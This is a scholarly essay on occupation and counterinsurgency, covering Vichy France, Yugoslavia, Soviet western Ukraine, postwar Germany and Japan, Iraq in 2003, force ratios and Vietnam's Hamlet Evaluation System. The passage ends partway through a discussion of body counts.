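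The French cooperated partly out of fear. Germany still held about a million French prisoners of war and could occupy the south at any time. According to Occhino and colleagues, French leaders saw collaboration as a lesser evil than violent seizure, and their cooperation kept Germany's costs of extraction low. But fear of losing the south cannot explain why the payments rose in 1943, because German troops had already occupied it in November 1942.

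French leaders also had their own aims. In 1941 they expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a good position in German-run Europe. They handed over far more money and manpower than the armistice required, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, which summarizes the 2008 version of the work on the payments.

Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, ask why a country as nationalistic as France collaborated, when its leaders could have fought on from abroad in 1940 or changed sides later. They answer that right-wing nationalists expected Germany to win and saw collaboration as a way to suppress the French left. Resisters were nationalists too, so nationalism cannot explain who joined which side, and domestic rivalries and the course of the war explain it better. A conqueror can therefore recruit from one faction of a divided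 society, but it also acquires that faction's enemies, as it did in France, where the collaborators helped create the resistance by persecuting the left.

Vichy collaborated with Germany but did not obey it in everything. According to Reviews in History, Vichy's counterintelligence service arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942, and several dozen of them were executed.

It is harder to establish whether local rule also reduced violence. Ferwerda and Miller compared municipalities on either side of the line between the German and Vichy zones, assuming that its exact position was locally arbitrary. They found less resistance on the Vichy side and attributed the difference to French rule. Kocher and Monteiro argue in *Lines of Demarcation* (2016) that strategic railways explain the difference. The German zone had the rail lines most worth sabotaging, so there would have been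 more attacks there whoever governed. If they are right, the comparison is not evidence that local rule reduces resistance, though Germany would still have needed far fewer of its own policemen and clerks where the French governed.

### Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia's army collapsed in eleven days in April 1941, even faster than France's, but an uprising began in Serbia that summer. The German army ordered its troops to shoot 100 hostages for every German killed and 50 for every German wounded. In October it killed more than 2,000 people in the town of Kragujevac alone. The uprising had failed by the end of the year. The royalist Chetniks, one of the two main resistance movements, cut back their attacks, partly because they feared more reprisals. The other movement, the Communist-led Partisans, retreated into the mountains of Bosnia and grew.

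The occupiers had collaborators in Yugoslavia too, including a Serbian government in Belgrade and a new Croatian state under the fascist Ustaša. The Ustaša killed so many Serbs that many survivors fled to the Partisans for protection. Germany obtained copper and bauxite from Yugoslavia, but by late 1943 it kept more than a dozen divisions there. German rule was more brutal in Yugoslavia than in France, yet control was harder to maintain, which complicates Liberman's argument. However, his argument concerns industrial societies, and Yugoslavia was poor, mountainous and mostly rural, with fewer factories to supervise and more places to hide.

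Yugoslavia also complicates an objection to Liberman's evidence. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) points out that Liberman could study only countries that a conqueror had begun to exploit. People who fight hard against an invasion probably also resist an occupation, so the sample leaves out the hardest cases. Germany might have had far more trouble governing Britain than France. The bias is likely real, but Yugoslavia's quick military collapse was a poor guide to what followed there, and in western Ukraine a population that resisted hard was eventually subdued.

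### The Soviet campaign in western Ukraine

The Soviet Union annexed western Ukraine from Poland in 1939, lost it to Germany in 1941 and returned in 1944. German intelligence estimated that the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), which was fighting for an independent state, had 80,000 to 100,000 men. Zhukov (2007) writes in *Examining the Authoritarian Model of Counter-insurgency* that by autumn 1944 the UPA moved freely across about a quarter of Ukraine, home to more than 10 million people, and ran a shadow government there.

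Soviet commanders first tried to wear the insurgents down. Regular troops searched the forests with little idea of where the insurgents were. As late as July 1946, 75 percent of 3,753 operations in the region produced no results. Security police had more success in the villages. They would seal off a village, impose a curfew and spend several days searching houses and interrogating residents before going into the nearby woods. They executed suspects in public, held insurgents' families hostage and deported whole villages where support for the UPA was widespread.

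The Soviets counted 476,360 "bandits and others" killed, captured or surrendered in 1944–46, about five times the highest German estimate of the UPA's strength. The insurgents replaced some of their losses, but many of those counted were probably not fighters. The police measured success in kills and detentions, and Zhukov notes that they could inflate both by making needless arrests or inventing figures. The authorities deported 175,063 people between 1944 and 1952, at least three-quarters of them women and children under 15.

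After Moscow replaced the local leadership in 1947, the security ministries put more effort into informers, censuses, identity papers and propaganda. *Gender and Policing in Soviet West Ukraine, 1944-1948* (Burds, 2001) recounts how informers had already led police to the hideout of the head of the UPA's feared security service in January 1947. The insurgents relied on women for many vital tasks, so the police increasingly recruited women as informers. Captured fighters and defectors were useful because they could get close to their former comrades. In March 1950 police killed the UPA's commander, Roman Shukhevych, and that July the movement's leaders ordered the remaining units to demobilize. The main campaign had taken six years, and occasional attacks continued into the 1950s.

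Moscow had no equivalent of Vichy in western Ukraine. Many residents were afraid to take official posts because the UPA killed collaborators and their families, so the authorities brought in party members from elsewhere, many of whom spoke no Ukrainian. But the UPA had little outside help, only intermittent support from Western governments, and after the war Polish and Czechoslovak border troops helped close off its escape routes. Resistance in Lithuania, where the Soviet police used similar methods, was also defeated by 1953. Juodis's *Sovietų saugumas prieš ukrainiečių ir lietuvių partizanus 1944–1953 metais* describes the early fighting in Ukraine as fiercer than in Lithuania.

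### When indiscriminate violence backfires

*Regimes and Revolt* (Ucko 2016) describes the popular image of authoritarian counterinsurgency as burned villages and a cowering people. The record of the Soviet campaign suggests that some of its brutality delayed victory, even though the eventual victory seems to confirm that such methods work. Soviet officials offered amnesty to insurgents and then often punished those who accepted, so insurgents could not count on being spared if they surrendered. Surrenders fell from 32 percent of insurgents removed from the fight in 1945 to 16 percent in 1946.

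The police also sent out units dressed as insurgents, who tortured, raped and killed villagers to discredit the UPA. Villagers often recognized them by their speech and manners. In 1949 the military prosecutor for Ukraine complained in a secret memorandum that these raids made the struggle against the insurgents harder and undermined the authority of Soviet law.

Collective punishment also weakens the incentive to obey. Suppose a villager who helps the insurgents runs a 30 percent risk of arrest or death, and one who stays out of it runs a 5 percent risk. If reprisals against the whole village raise the second risk to 30 percent, staying out is no safer than helping, and the insurgents at least offer weapons and a place to hide. To punish only those who helped, the police usually need neighbors to tell them who did what.

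The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that people inform when the side they are helping can protect them. Control therefore produces information as well as depending on it, and a government that is already winning can more easily use violence selectively. In Zhukov's simulations, summarized by The Journalist's Resource, civilian deaths also fell as one side consolidated its control. Selective violence tends to accompany success, but this does not prove that it caused the success.

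Insurgents can also lose popular support through violence. *Choosing Violence in Irregular Wars* uses declassified documents to show how the Ukrainian Insurgent Army's (UPA) violent campaign against collective farms gradually turned its own rural supporters against it. The UPA recognized the damage only afterward. Villagers harmed by both sides had reason to want the stronger side to win quickly.

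Indiscriminate violence doesn't always provoke more attacks than it prevents, though. Jason Lyall, in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages it did not shell. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. The study measures attacks only in the months around each strike, so it cannot show whether shelling made Chechnya easier to govern in the long run.

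Terror is most likely to backfire when its victims can reach an armed group able to protect them. Serbs fleeing the Ustaša could reach Partisan territory, and in 1944 a Ukrainian peasant could join the Ukrainian Insurgent Army, which moved freely over a large region. By 1949 that army was hungry, hunted and losing men to desertion and suicide, so joining it offered little protection from the police.

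Deportation is closer to brute force than to coercion. A government that cannot tell which families feed the insurgents can remove all of them, and it does not need them to choose to comply. Zhukov (2015) finds that at least 90 of 307 counterinsurgency campaigns since the Napoleonic era used forced resettlement, and the Soviet Union relocated 11.89 million of its own citizens between 1920 and 1952. But deported people no longer work the land they came from, so deportation suits a conqueror who wants territory better than one who wants what its inhabitants produce.

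The Soviet authorities did not rely on terror alone either. *The Soviet Counterinsurgency in the Western Borderlands* (Statiev, 2010) examines their security measures together with populist policies meant to win people over. Moscow built industry and taught people to read, although Zhukov thinks police abuses overshadowed these efforts.

### How German and Soviet control ended

Allied armies, not the resistance, drove Germany out of France in 1944, and the Red Army helped the Partisans take Belgrade that October. The prospect of an Allied victory had already changed what was prudent. French leaders who collaborated in 1940 expected Germany to win, but by 1943 a German victory was unlikely. In western Ukraine, the insurgents hoped for a war between the Soviet Union and the West, but it never came, and Soviet rule there lasted until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

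Informers helped keep that rule stable after the fighting ended. Harrison (2019) writes that every state recruits informers against its active enemies, but communist states also watched much larger numbers of people who might become enemies. He considers this one reason those states outlasted other modern authoritarian regimes.

The eastern European countries that Moscow dominated but did not annex are the weakest part of Liberman's case. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but little from the others. Later it subsidized its allies. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that put the subsidy at $17 billion a year. Liberman counts the allies' own military spending as a return on this money, but Brooks doubts that their armies were loyal enough to be worth it. Large uprisings were rare, but perhaps only because Moscow spent money on troops and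 subsidies. Brooks regards the expense as a principal reason Moscow gave up the region in the late 1980s.

He also doubts that a conqueror could repeat in today's richest countries what Germany did in France. Companies now spread production across many countries and depend on partners abroad, so an invader might capture a factory that makes only one part of a product. More of these countries' wealth also depends on skilled workers' knowledge, and an occupier can measure coal output more easily than an engineer's effort. These arguments are deductive, since nobody has conquered such an economy, and they apply much less to countries that live mainly from oil or minerals.

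## The occupations of Germany, Japan and Iraq

Unlike the conquerors of France and western Ukraine, the United States and its allies did not intend to stay in Germany and Japan after 1945, so they needed governments there that would remain friendly once the troops had gone. They got such governments, with almost no violence after the surrenders. President Bush cited both countries as precedents shortly before American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. The invasion forces also completely defeated the enemy's army, but within months the Americans were fighting an insurgency.

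| | Western Germany | Japan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the war | Armed forces surrendered unconditionally, May 1945 | Government accepted Allied terms, August 1945 | No surrender; leaders fled, April 2003 |
| Institutions still working | Much local administration, but no central government | Emperor, cabinet, parliament, civil service | Few, after looting |
| Troops at first | 1.6 million Americans in Europe; about 100 per 1,000 people in the American zone | About 355,000 Americans; 5 per 1,000 | About 150,000; 6 per 1,000 |
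| Formal end of occupation | 1955 | 1952 | 2004 |
| Troops after that | Stayed as allies | Stayed as allies | Left in 2011, returned in 2014 |
| Shared outside enemy | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | None |

### Two surrenders

Japan still had a working government in August 1945. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003) describes its cabinet, parliament and civil service as intact and ready to cooperate. Japan also had about four million armed troops at home and another 3.5 million scattered across its former empire, and the Americans could not be sure all of them would obey the emperor's order to surrender. The government sent members of the imperial family to China and elsewhere to oversee the surrender of troops there. At Japan's request, General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, let the army and navy ministries demobilize their own forces. The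 ministries finished demobilizing the troops at home by mid-October, while American teams watched and searched for hidden weapons.

MacArthur governed in much the same way. His headquarters for civil affairs employed about 3,500 people at its peak, and only a quarter of them worked on the reform program. They sent instructions to Japanese ministries, governors and mayors, and small American teams in the provinces reported on whether officials carried them out. Washington had chosen this arrangement to save troops.

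Japan's surrender was unconditional in name, but its leaders had cared most about keeping the emperor and had asked for a guarantee of his position. The American reply put him under MacArthur's authority and left Japan's eventual form of government to "the freely expressed will of the Japanese people." This was not a promise, but it gave them some reason to hope that the throne would survive. Although 77 percent of Americans in a June 1945 poll wanted the emperor severely punished, the United States kept him on the throne. He was the one person whose order to stop fighting nearly every Japanese soldier would obey.

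Germany had nobody comparable. Hitler killed himself on April 30, 1945, the armed forces surrendered a week later, and the Allies arrested what remained of the government on May 23. They divided the country into four zones and ruled it themselves. In their zone, the Americans removed Nazis from important posts and took charge themselves until they could train acceptable Germans. Edelstein notes in *Occupational Hazards* (2004) that the Allies had abandoned this purge by 1949 because the Cold War made rebuilding Germany more urgent.

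Most of the American army soon went home. According to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), the Army switched to police-style occupation in October 1945 and created a Constabulary with one man for every 450 Germans in its zone. The Constabulary was large enough for its work, which was enforcing public order and chasing black marketeers. Dobbins and colleagues count no American combat deaths in either Germany or Japan after the surrenders.

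### Iraq after the fall of Baghdad

American troops took central Baghdad on April 9, 2003, three weeks after the invasion began, but no one surrendered on Iraq's behalf. Saddam Hussein went into hiding, and most of his soldiers took off their uniforms and went home, many with their weapons. Looters then stripped most of the ministries, as well as hospitals and ammunition dumps. American soldiers had no orders to police the city and generally stood by.

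L. Paul Bremer arrived in May to head the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government. On May 16 the Authority barred the top four ranks of Saddam's Baath Party from public employment and removed all full party members from the top three levels of management in ministries, universities and hospitals. Many Iraqis had joined the party to advance their careers, so this "de-Baathification" dismissed experienced administrators and teachers along with Saddam's enforcers. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 20,000 to 100,000.

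A week later Bremer dissolved the army, the Defense Ministry and the intelligence services. Several hundred thousand men lost their pay and standing. Under the order, anyone who had reached the rank of colonel was presumed to be a senior Baathist and received no severance pay unless he could prove otherwise. Former soldiers protested in Baghdad, and in June American troops shot two of them dead. The authority then agreed to pay most of the former soldiers a monthly stipend.

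Bremer later argued that there had been no army left to dissolve. Its conscripts had gone home, looters had wrecked its barracks, and recalling its mostly Sunni Arab officers might have turned the Shia majority and the Kurds against the occupation. This is a serious defense, but the protests showed that officers who wanted to come back were easy to find, and the Americans could have paid and registered them from the start without reassembling the old divisions.

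Purging officials and disbanding an army need not cause a revolt. The American authorities in Japan barred about 200,000 people from public office, nearly 3 for every 1,000 inhabitants. Estimates for Iraq range from 1 to 4 per 1,000. Japan also disbanded a far larger army. But Japan's own ministries carried out the purge and demobilization, and the state kept paying and policing people throughout. The Iraqi purge came just after the state had collapsed, and it signaled to Sunni Arabs, who had long dominated the officer corps, that they were losing power for good. A dismissed officer who stayed at home had no salary and little prospect of one. He expected to suffer whether or not he complied, so he had less to lose by fighting. He also knew how to fight, and the unguarded dumps held plenty of explosives.

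The violence began before either order could have had much effect. On April 28 American soldiers in Fallujah, west of Baghdad, fired on a crowd of protesters and killed more than a dozen. The soldiers said they had come under fire. Ambushes and roadside bombs became common over the summer, and in July the American commander in the region, General John Abizaid, called the attacks a guerrilla campaign. In August, bombers struck the Jordanian embassy, the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad and a Shia shrine in Najaf. The UN bombing killed the head of its mission, and the UN withdrew most of its foreign staff. Insurgents also attacked police stations and recruits, which made working for the new government dangerous. According to RAND's *Conducting Counterinsurgency Operations*, Iraqis seemed at first to forgive mistakes such as shootings at checkpoints, but did not understand why the coalition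 used force so inconsistently. Inconsistent force gives people less reason to follow the rules, because they can't tell what will get them shot.

That autumn the occupation still looked successful by some measures. The National Interest (2003) reported that several thousand resistance fighters, and almost three-fourths of the leaders pictured on the American "deck of cards," were dead or in custody. Yet November was the deadliest month for American troops since the invasion. They captured Saddam in December, but the insurgency kept growing because most of its fighters did not depend on his orders. The coalition formally returned sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004, but about 150,000 foreign troops stayed.

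### Edelstein's 24 occupations

Germany and Japan are unusual in that their occupations succeeded. Edelstein compared 24 occupations that began between 1815 and 1982, and judged seven successes, four mixed and thirteen failures. He counted only cases in which the occupier did not claim the territory permanently, so he left out colonies and wartime German rule in France. He also excluded UN missions, and did not score Iraq or three other occupations that were still under way when he wrote.

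Edelstein defines an occupation as successful if it achieves enough of the occupier's goals to justify the money spent, the lives lost and the opportunities missed, and if the results last after the troops leave. The main goal is the occupier's security, so a successful occupation need not produce a democracy. Edelstein counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea as a success because it left a communist ally in place.

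Weighing gains against costs requires judgment. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, announced nearly 120 times in the next 25 years that it would leave, and stayed until 1954. Edelstein calls the occupation a failure because it was long and expensive and fed Egyptian nationalism. The historian Niall Ferguson calls it a success because Britain kept its route through the Suez Canal.

Edelstein argues that an occupier needs years to build a government that will survive after it leaves, but the longer it stays, the more the population resents it and the more its own voters want to bring the troops home. An outside enemy that both sides fear eases both pressures, he argues, because the population puts up with the occupier as a protector and the occupier considers the country worth the expense.

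| Threat to the occupied territory | Successes | Mixed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside enemy that both sides feared | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Internal divisions | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Attitudes in Germany fit the argument. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, recalled that the Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where the Soviet army was closest. Germans elsewhere in the American zone were more willing to criticize them. Japan's prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, wrote that without MacArthur the northern island of Hokkaido might have become another East Germany. Edelstein points out that Stalin had probably already given up on Japan, but Yoshida's belief in the danger was what mattered.

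Fear of the Soviet Union cannot explain why Japan was so quiet at first, though. Japanese soldiers laid down their arms in 1945, well before the Cold War took shape. Many Japanese liberals and leftists saw the Americans as liberators until 1947, and lost faith in them when Washington began to treat Japan as an ally against Moscow and purged communists. The shared enemy better explains why the occupation could last nearly seven years and end in an alliance.

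This striking pattern comes largely from one international crisis. The seven cases with a shared enemy all began in 1943 or 1945. They had much else in common, including the aftermath of a total war and, in six of them, American money and troops. Edelstein also judged both how threatened each territory was and how its occupation turned out, and he already knew the results when he did so.

Edelstein names two other conditions for success, the first being that the population needs help to rebuild. Five of the seven occupations that met this condition succeeded, while eleven of the thirteen that clearly did not failed. The second is a believable promise to leave, which is assurance applied to a whole population. None of the twelve occupiers whose promises lacked credibility succeeded. Announcing a departure date seldom helps, because it reassures nobody if people doubt it and lets opponents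 wait for the troops to go if they believe it. Edelstein prefers handing over power in stages in return for cooperation, as the Allies did in Italy from 1943, when they returned the south to Italian administration while still fighting in the north.

Iraq met none of the three conditions well. Its people feared different enemies. Many Sunni Arabs feared Iran and a Shia-run government. Many Shia feared the Baathists' return and remembered that the United States had not helped their 1991 uprising against Saddam. The Kurds, who feared rule from Baghdad, wanted American protection, and their region saw few attacks on American troops. In the summer of 2004, Edelstein judged that the occupation was heading toward failure.

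### Other explanations

Germany and Japan had capable civil services, fairly homogeneous populations and some experience of elections. Iraq had been under one-party rule for 35 years and was divided among Sunni Arabs, Shia Arabs and Kurds. These differences surely mattered, but several cases suggest that such conditions do not by themselves determine the outcome of an occupation.

Austria is the most useful of these cases. The Western powers and the Soviet Union occupied different parts of it from 1945 to 1955, so both governed people with the same nationality, civil service and political history. Edelstein counts the western occupation as a success and the Soviet one as a failure. The Soviets took reparations and wanted Austrians to adopt communism, which the voters rejected, and people in the east saw the occupier itself as the threat. The comparison cannot separate fear of the Soviet Union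 from dislike of how it behaved, but it shows that a capable and homogeneous society will not cooperate with just any occupier. The Allied occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War supports the same conclusion. It broke down early, partly because France, Britain and the United States wanted different things from it, and Germany became a threat again.

Experience of democracy is a weak explanation for the calm of 1945. All Japanese men over 25 had been able to vote since 1925, but the emperor appointed the prime minister and civilians did not control the military. Earlier elections may have made later ones easier to hold, but Japanese troops stopped fighting because the emperor told them to.

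Dobbins and colleagues put more weight on effort. Bosnia and Kosovo were bitterly divided, yet no Americans died in combat in either place after the fighting ended. Both had close to 20 foreign soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants at the start. Per head, Kosovo received 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops as Afghanistan. Japan doesn't fit this account well. It had only 5 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants and received less aid per head than Haiti, where a later American intervention achieved little. Dobbins and colleagues explain the small force by the cooperation of Japan's existing authorities, its homogeneity and the scale of its defeat. So a large force may make even a divided society governable, while a small one may be enough if the existing state cooperates. In Iraq in 2003, society was divided, the state had collapsed, and the occupiers had few troops. Edelstein adds that resources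 don't explain why a great power would commit them in the first place. He argues that it does so where it sees a threat to itself.

Better preparation also helped. During the Second World War, the United States trained officers at Yale, the University of Virginia and elsewhere in military government and the languages of the countries they would help run. The Pentagon set up its office for postwar Iraq only two months before the invasion, and a critic in The New York Review of Books called the neglect of the aftermath a profound flaw in the war plan. But even the planners for Japan expected an occupation of only two or three years. The United States also occupied southern Korea in 1945, with unclear goals and poorly qualified leaders. Koreans had just escaped Japanese rule and wanted independence, so they might not have welcomed another foreign army even if it had planned better.

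The way a war is won may also affect what follows. By 1945 bombing had left nearly nine million Japanese homeless, and people were going hungry. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the quicker and less bloody the victory, the harder it can be to stabilize the country afterward, because more of the losing side is still able and willing to fight. If so, weapons that lower the cost of conquest (*W* in the earlier inequality) could raise the yearly cost of control (*C*). Speed alone cannot explain the difficulty, since France fell in six weeks in 1940 and its officials then cooperated with Germany, as their government told them to.

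### Twenty per thousand

The number of troops needed to keep order in an occupied country depends largely on its population rather than the strength of its army, so it can exceed the number needed to win the war. In February 2003 the US Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called the estimate "wildly off the mark." Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said it was not logical that the aftermath should take as many forces as winning the war.

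The usual way to estimate the second number is a force ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Quinlivan, an analyst at the research organization RAND, applied it to Iraq in 2003, as the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) recounts:

25,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 500,000.

The United States had about 150,000 troops in Iraq when Baghdad fell, according to Downsizing Government's *Rightsizing U.S. Ground Forces*. That is 6 per 1,000 Iraqis, less than a third of the target. The ratio also counts local forces, and The National Interest put Iraq's new police, soldiers and guards at more than 100,000 by early November, which brings the total to about 250,000, or 10 per 1,000. Many of these recruits had little training, and large numbers deserted or refused to fight when uprisings broke out the following April. The American force was also poorly suited to occupation.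 *The Iraq War* describes it as mostly heavy armored divisions trained for conventional war.

The United States could hardly have kept 500,000 soldiers in Iraq in any case, because soldiers have to come home between tours. If a fraction *f* of an army is deployed at any time on tours of length *L*, each soldier gets *L*(1/*f* − 1) at home between tours. In Quinlivan's example, an army with a fifth of its troops away on six-month tours can give each soldier two years at home. Keeping 500,000 soldiers in Iraq on one-year tours, with a year at home in between, would have required a million soldiers, about twice as many as the whole active Army had.

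Quinlivan's 1995 article offers less support for the ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 people than the ratio's later fame suggests. He reasoned that guarding people and cutting insurgents off from them takes forces in proportion to the population, regardless of the number of guerrillas. He then listed the ratios various governments had used. The United States had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in ordinary times. India had 5.7 security personnel per 1,000 in Punjab, where it was fighting Sikh militants. Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952 (some 111,000 soldiers, police and special constables for 5.5 million people) and in Northern Ireland (about 32,000 for 1.6 million). The Malayan campaign took twelve years, and the one in Northern Ireland had lasted more than 25 by 1995. Quinlivan called his cases suggestive rather than definitive, and wrote that enough troops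 were necessary for success but did not guarantee it.

The occupations of the 1940s show how much the number of security personnel needed to control a country can vary. At 20 per 1,000 residents, Japan would have needed more than 1.4 million. It had about a quarter as many American troops, slightly fewer per resident than Iraq had in 2003, and far too few police of its own to make up the difference.

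*Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (Woodford 2016) compares later studies that tested the rule on much larger samples. Jeffrey Friedman studied 173 insurgencies since the First World War and found no support for a threshold of 20 per 1,000. In his model, raising the force from 5 to 80 per 1,000 people in the area of operations improved the chance of success by less than 15 percent. Two analysts at the Center for Army Analysis, working with 74 cases, dropped troops per inhabitant from their model because it had no significant correlation with the outcome. The Institute for Defense Analyses found more support for the rule, but only after its analysts counted troops by local area and rescored some outcomes. In its results, 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 were associated with a 50 to 60 percent chance of success, and more than 40 with a chance above 75 percent.

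Counting by area makes sense because insurgents seldom operate evenly across a country. Few troops were needed in Iraqi Kurdistan, so a national average understates how many were available in Baghdad or Fallujah. Other teams compared troops with insurgents instead of inhabitants. The British defense laboratory Dstl found a 47 percent chance of success with ten troops per insurgent and 77 percent with a hundred. The Dupuy Institute found that numbers mattered most when an insurgency had broad popular support. In such wars, governments with five troops or fewer per insurgent lost every time, and those with ten or more won three-quarters of the time. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses and some at the Center for Army Analysis considered the estimates of insurgent numbers behind such ratios too unreliable to use.

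This does not prove that troops hardly matter, because governments send more of them where the insurgency is strongest, which would make troops look less useful than they are. Most of the studies also use a single average or peak figure for a years-long war, so they cannot show whether a large force at the start would have prevented the insurgency, which was Shinseki's concern in 2003. According to an analysis published by the U.S. Army, the number of troops needed rises with the level of violence and falls as local people make up more of the force.

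The Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual endorsed a ratio of 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents, which American, allied and Iraqi forces together reached during the 2007 surge. The 2009 joint manual left the figure out, and by 2014 neither manual gave any benchmark for force size.

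## Measuring pacification in Vietnam

A force ratio counts the people sent to control a country, but it doesn't measure how much of the country they control. The United States tried to measure that in South Vietnam, where American and South Vietnamese troops were fighting the Viet Cong, Communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. The war had no front line whose movement would show who was winning, so Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford who ran the Defense Department from 1961 to 1968, wanted to judge progress with numbers. His department collected them from village surveys, combat reports and sensors dropped along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos.

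The most ambitious of these efforts was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967 and was meant to grade every hamlet in the country every month. (A hamlet is a cluster of houses, and several hamlets make up a village.) *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the system as a population database combined with monthly surveys, and says it was highly controversial even at the time.

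### How a hamlet got its grade

The senior American adviser in each district, usually an Army major, filled in the forms. He lived in the district with a small staff and advised the Vietnamese official who ran it. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) compares his task to that of a sheriff in a small American county who has to say which neighborhoods are dangerous. The median district had 36 hamlets in 1969.

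The original worksheet had 18 indicators. Half concerned security, such as Viet Cong attacks, Viet Cong political activity and the hamlet's own defenses, and half concerned development, including local government, clinics, schools and public works. For each indicator, the adviser chose one of five descriptions, from A (best) to E (worst). The overall grade was the average, with A worth 5 points and E worth 1. Hamlets that the Viet Cong ruled outright went into a separate category. Because the grade was an average, high development scores could offset poor security. A hamlet with nine Ds for security and nine Bs for development received a C, which officials counted as "relatively secure."

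The Army commissioned a field test in 1967. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) interviewed advisers in 40 districts, and students from Saigon questioned 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. Most advisers relied on what they had seen and what the Vietnamese district chief told them. In 70 percent of the districts, they had no other American source. More than half had no training in Vietnamese. Only one of the six advisers with 80 or more hamlets to grade visited at least 80 percent of their assigned hamlets.

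The form itself caused some errors. The worksheet's entry on health mentioned only visits by medical teams, so some advisers gave an E to hamlets within easy reach of a good government clinic. The separate guidelines allowed a higher grade, but advisers short of time often worked from the worksheet alone, and several complained that its print was too small.

The overall grades had almost no correlation with what villagers reported (0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They agreed better with the views of hamlet chiefs (0.35), and better still when the comparison covered only security (0.53). Pool and colleagues called the security ratings highly reliable and the system basically sound. That judgment was generous, since a correlation of 0.53 means that one set of ratings accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation in the other. But the test also put the advisers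 at a disadvantage, because villagers knew about fewer than half of the topics. In addition, the students could not safely visit the worst hamlets, which narrowed the range of grades and so tended to lower the correlations.

Advisers also graded programs they were helping to run. Pool and colleagues looked for signs that this had inflated the grades and found few. Two of the 40 advisers reported pressure from their Vietnamese counterparts, and grades did not climb steadily over an adviser's tour. But the adviser's grade was more than a full letter higher than the researchers' in seven of 28 districts, and it was that much lower in only one. The evidence against inflation also relied partly on the advisers' own denials. The study warned against ever judging officers by their hamlets' scores.

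David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that his colleagues had hurried the work, delegated it and raised the grades over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, doubt that this was typical, because scores tended to fall over the period they studied, which began in 1970. At least in 1967, ignorance seems to have been a bigger problem than dishonesty, since even an honest adviser who did not speak Vietnamese could not easily find out what villagers thought.

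Clerks punched the answers onto cards, and computers in Saigon and Washington turned them into tables, trend lines and maps of the graded hamlets. Officials used the results to allocate resources and report progress. In late 1967 they told the public that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later, in the Tet Offensive, Communist forces attacked more than 100 cities and towns. The two-thirds figure may have been accurate, but it did not measure how many fighters the Communists could assemble.

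Staffs closer to the fighting used the system less. Pool and colleagues found that at most regional headquarters, a junior officer read the reports and used material from them in briefings. Staff there considered the maps too small to plan from, and some did not trust the grades. District advisers complained that they never got back a detailed listing of their own data.

### The revised scoring

Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. The new version ran as a pilot in the second half of 1969 and came into use in 1970. Advisers and their Vietnamese counterparts answered 169 narrower questions, some monthly and some quarterly, such as whether the Viet Cong collected taxes or whether the village chief visited the hamlet. A computer then calculated the grades,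 which advisers had previously chosen themselves.

The computer used Bayes's rule, a formula for updating probabilities with new evidence. For each of 19 topics, it began by treating all five grades as equally likely. After each answer, it adjusted their probabilities using a table of how often hamlets of each grade would give that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guerrillas stay away for a month with probability 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.7 in a B, 0.4 in a C, 0.2 in a D and 0.1 in an E. One report of a guerrilla-free month raises the chance that the hamlet is an A from 20 to 39 percent. If an A counts as 5 and an E as 1, the hamlet's expected score is then 3.91. A second reassuring answer with the same probabilities raises the score to 4.36, and a third raises it to 4.56. The computer rounded each score to a whole number, so the hamlet would be a B on that topic after two reassuring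 answers and an A after three.

The computer then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one score was left. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 became a 4. The method looked more scientific than it was. The designers had obtained the probabilities by mailing a questionnaire to officers in the field. The answers varied widely, and the designers discarded the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

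Because the probabilities were secret, an adviser could no longer simply give a hamlet a B. But he could still slant his answers, and he still depended on the same district chiefs for many of them.

### Body counts and Phoenix quotas

The US Army preferred to count enemy dead. Its commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the Viet Cong lost more people through death and defection than they could recruit. But soldiers could not easily tell a dead guerrilla from a dead farmer, and units that reported more kills looked more successful. Suppose the insurgents lost 1,000 people a month and recruited 1,200. If units also killed 500 civilians and reported them as enemies, commanders would count 1,500 losses and conclude that the insurgency was shrinking by 300 a month, when it was growing by 200. It would grow even faster if the civilians' relatives joined.

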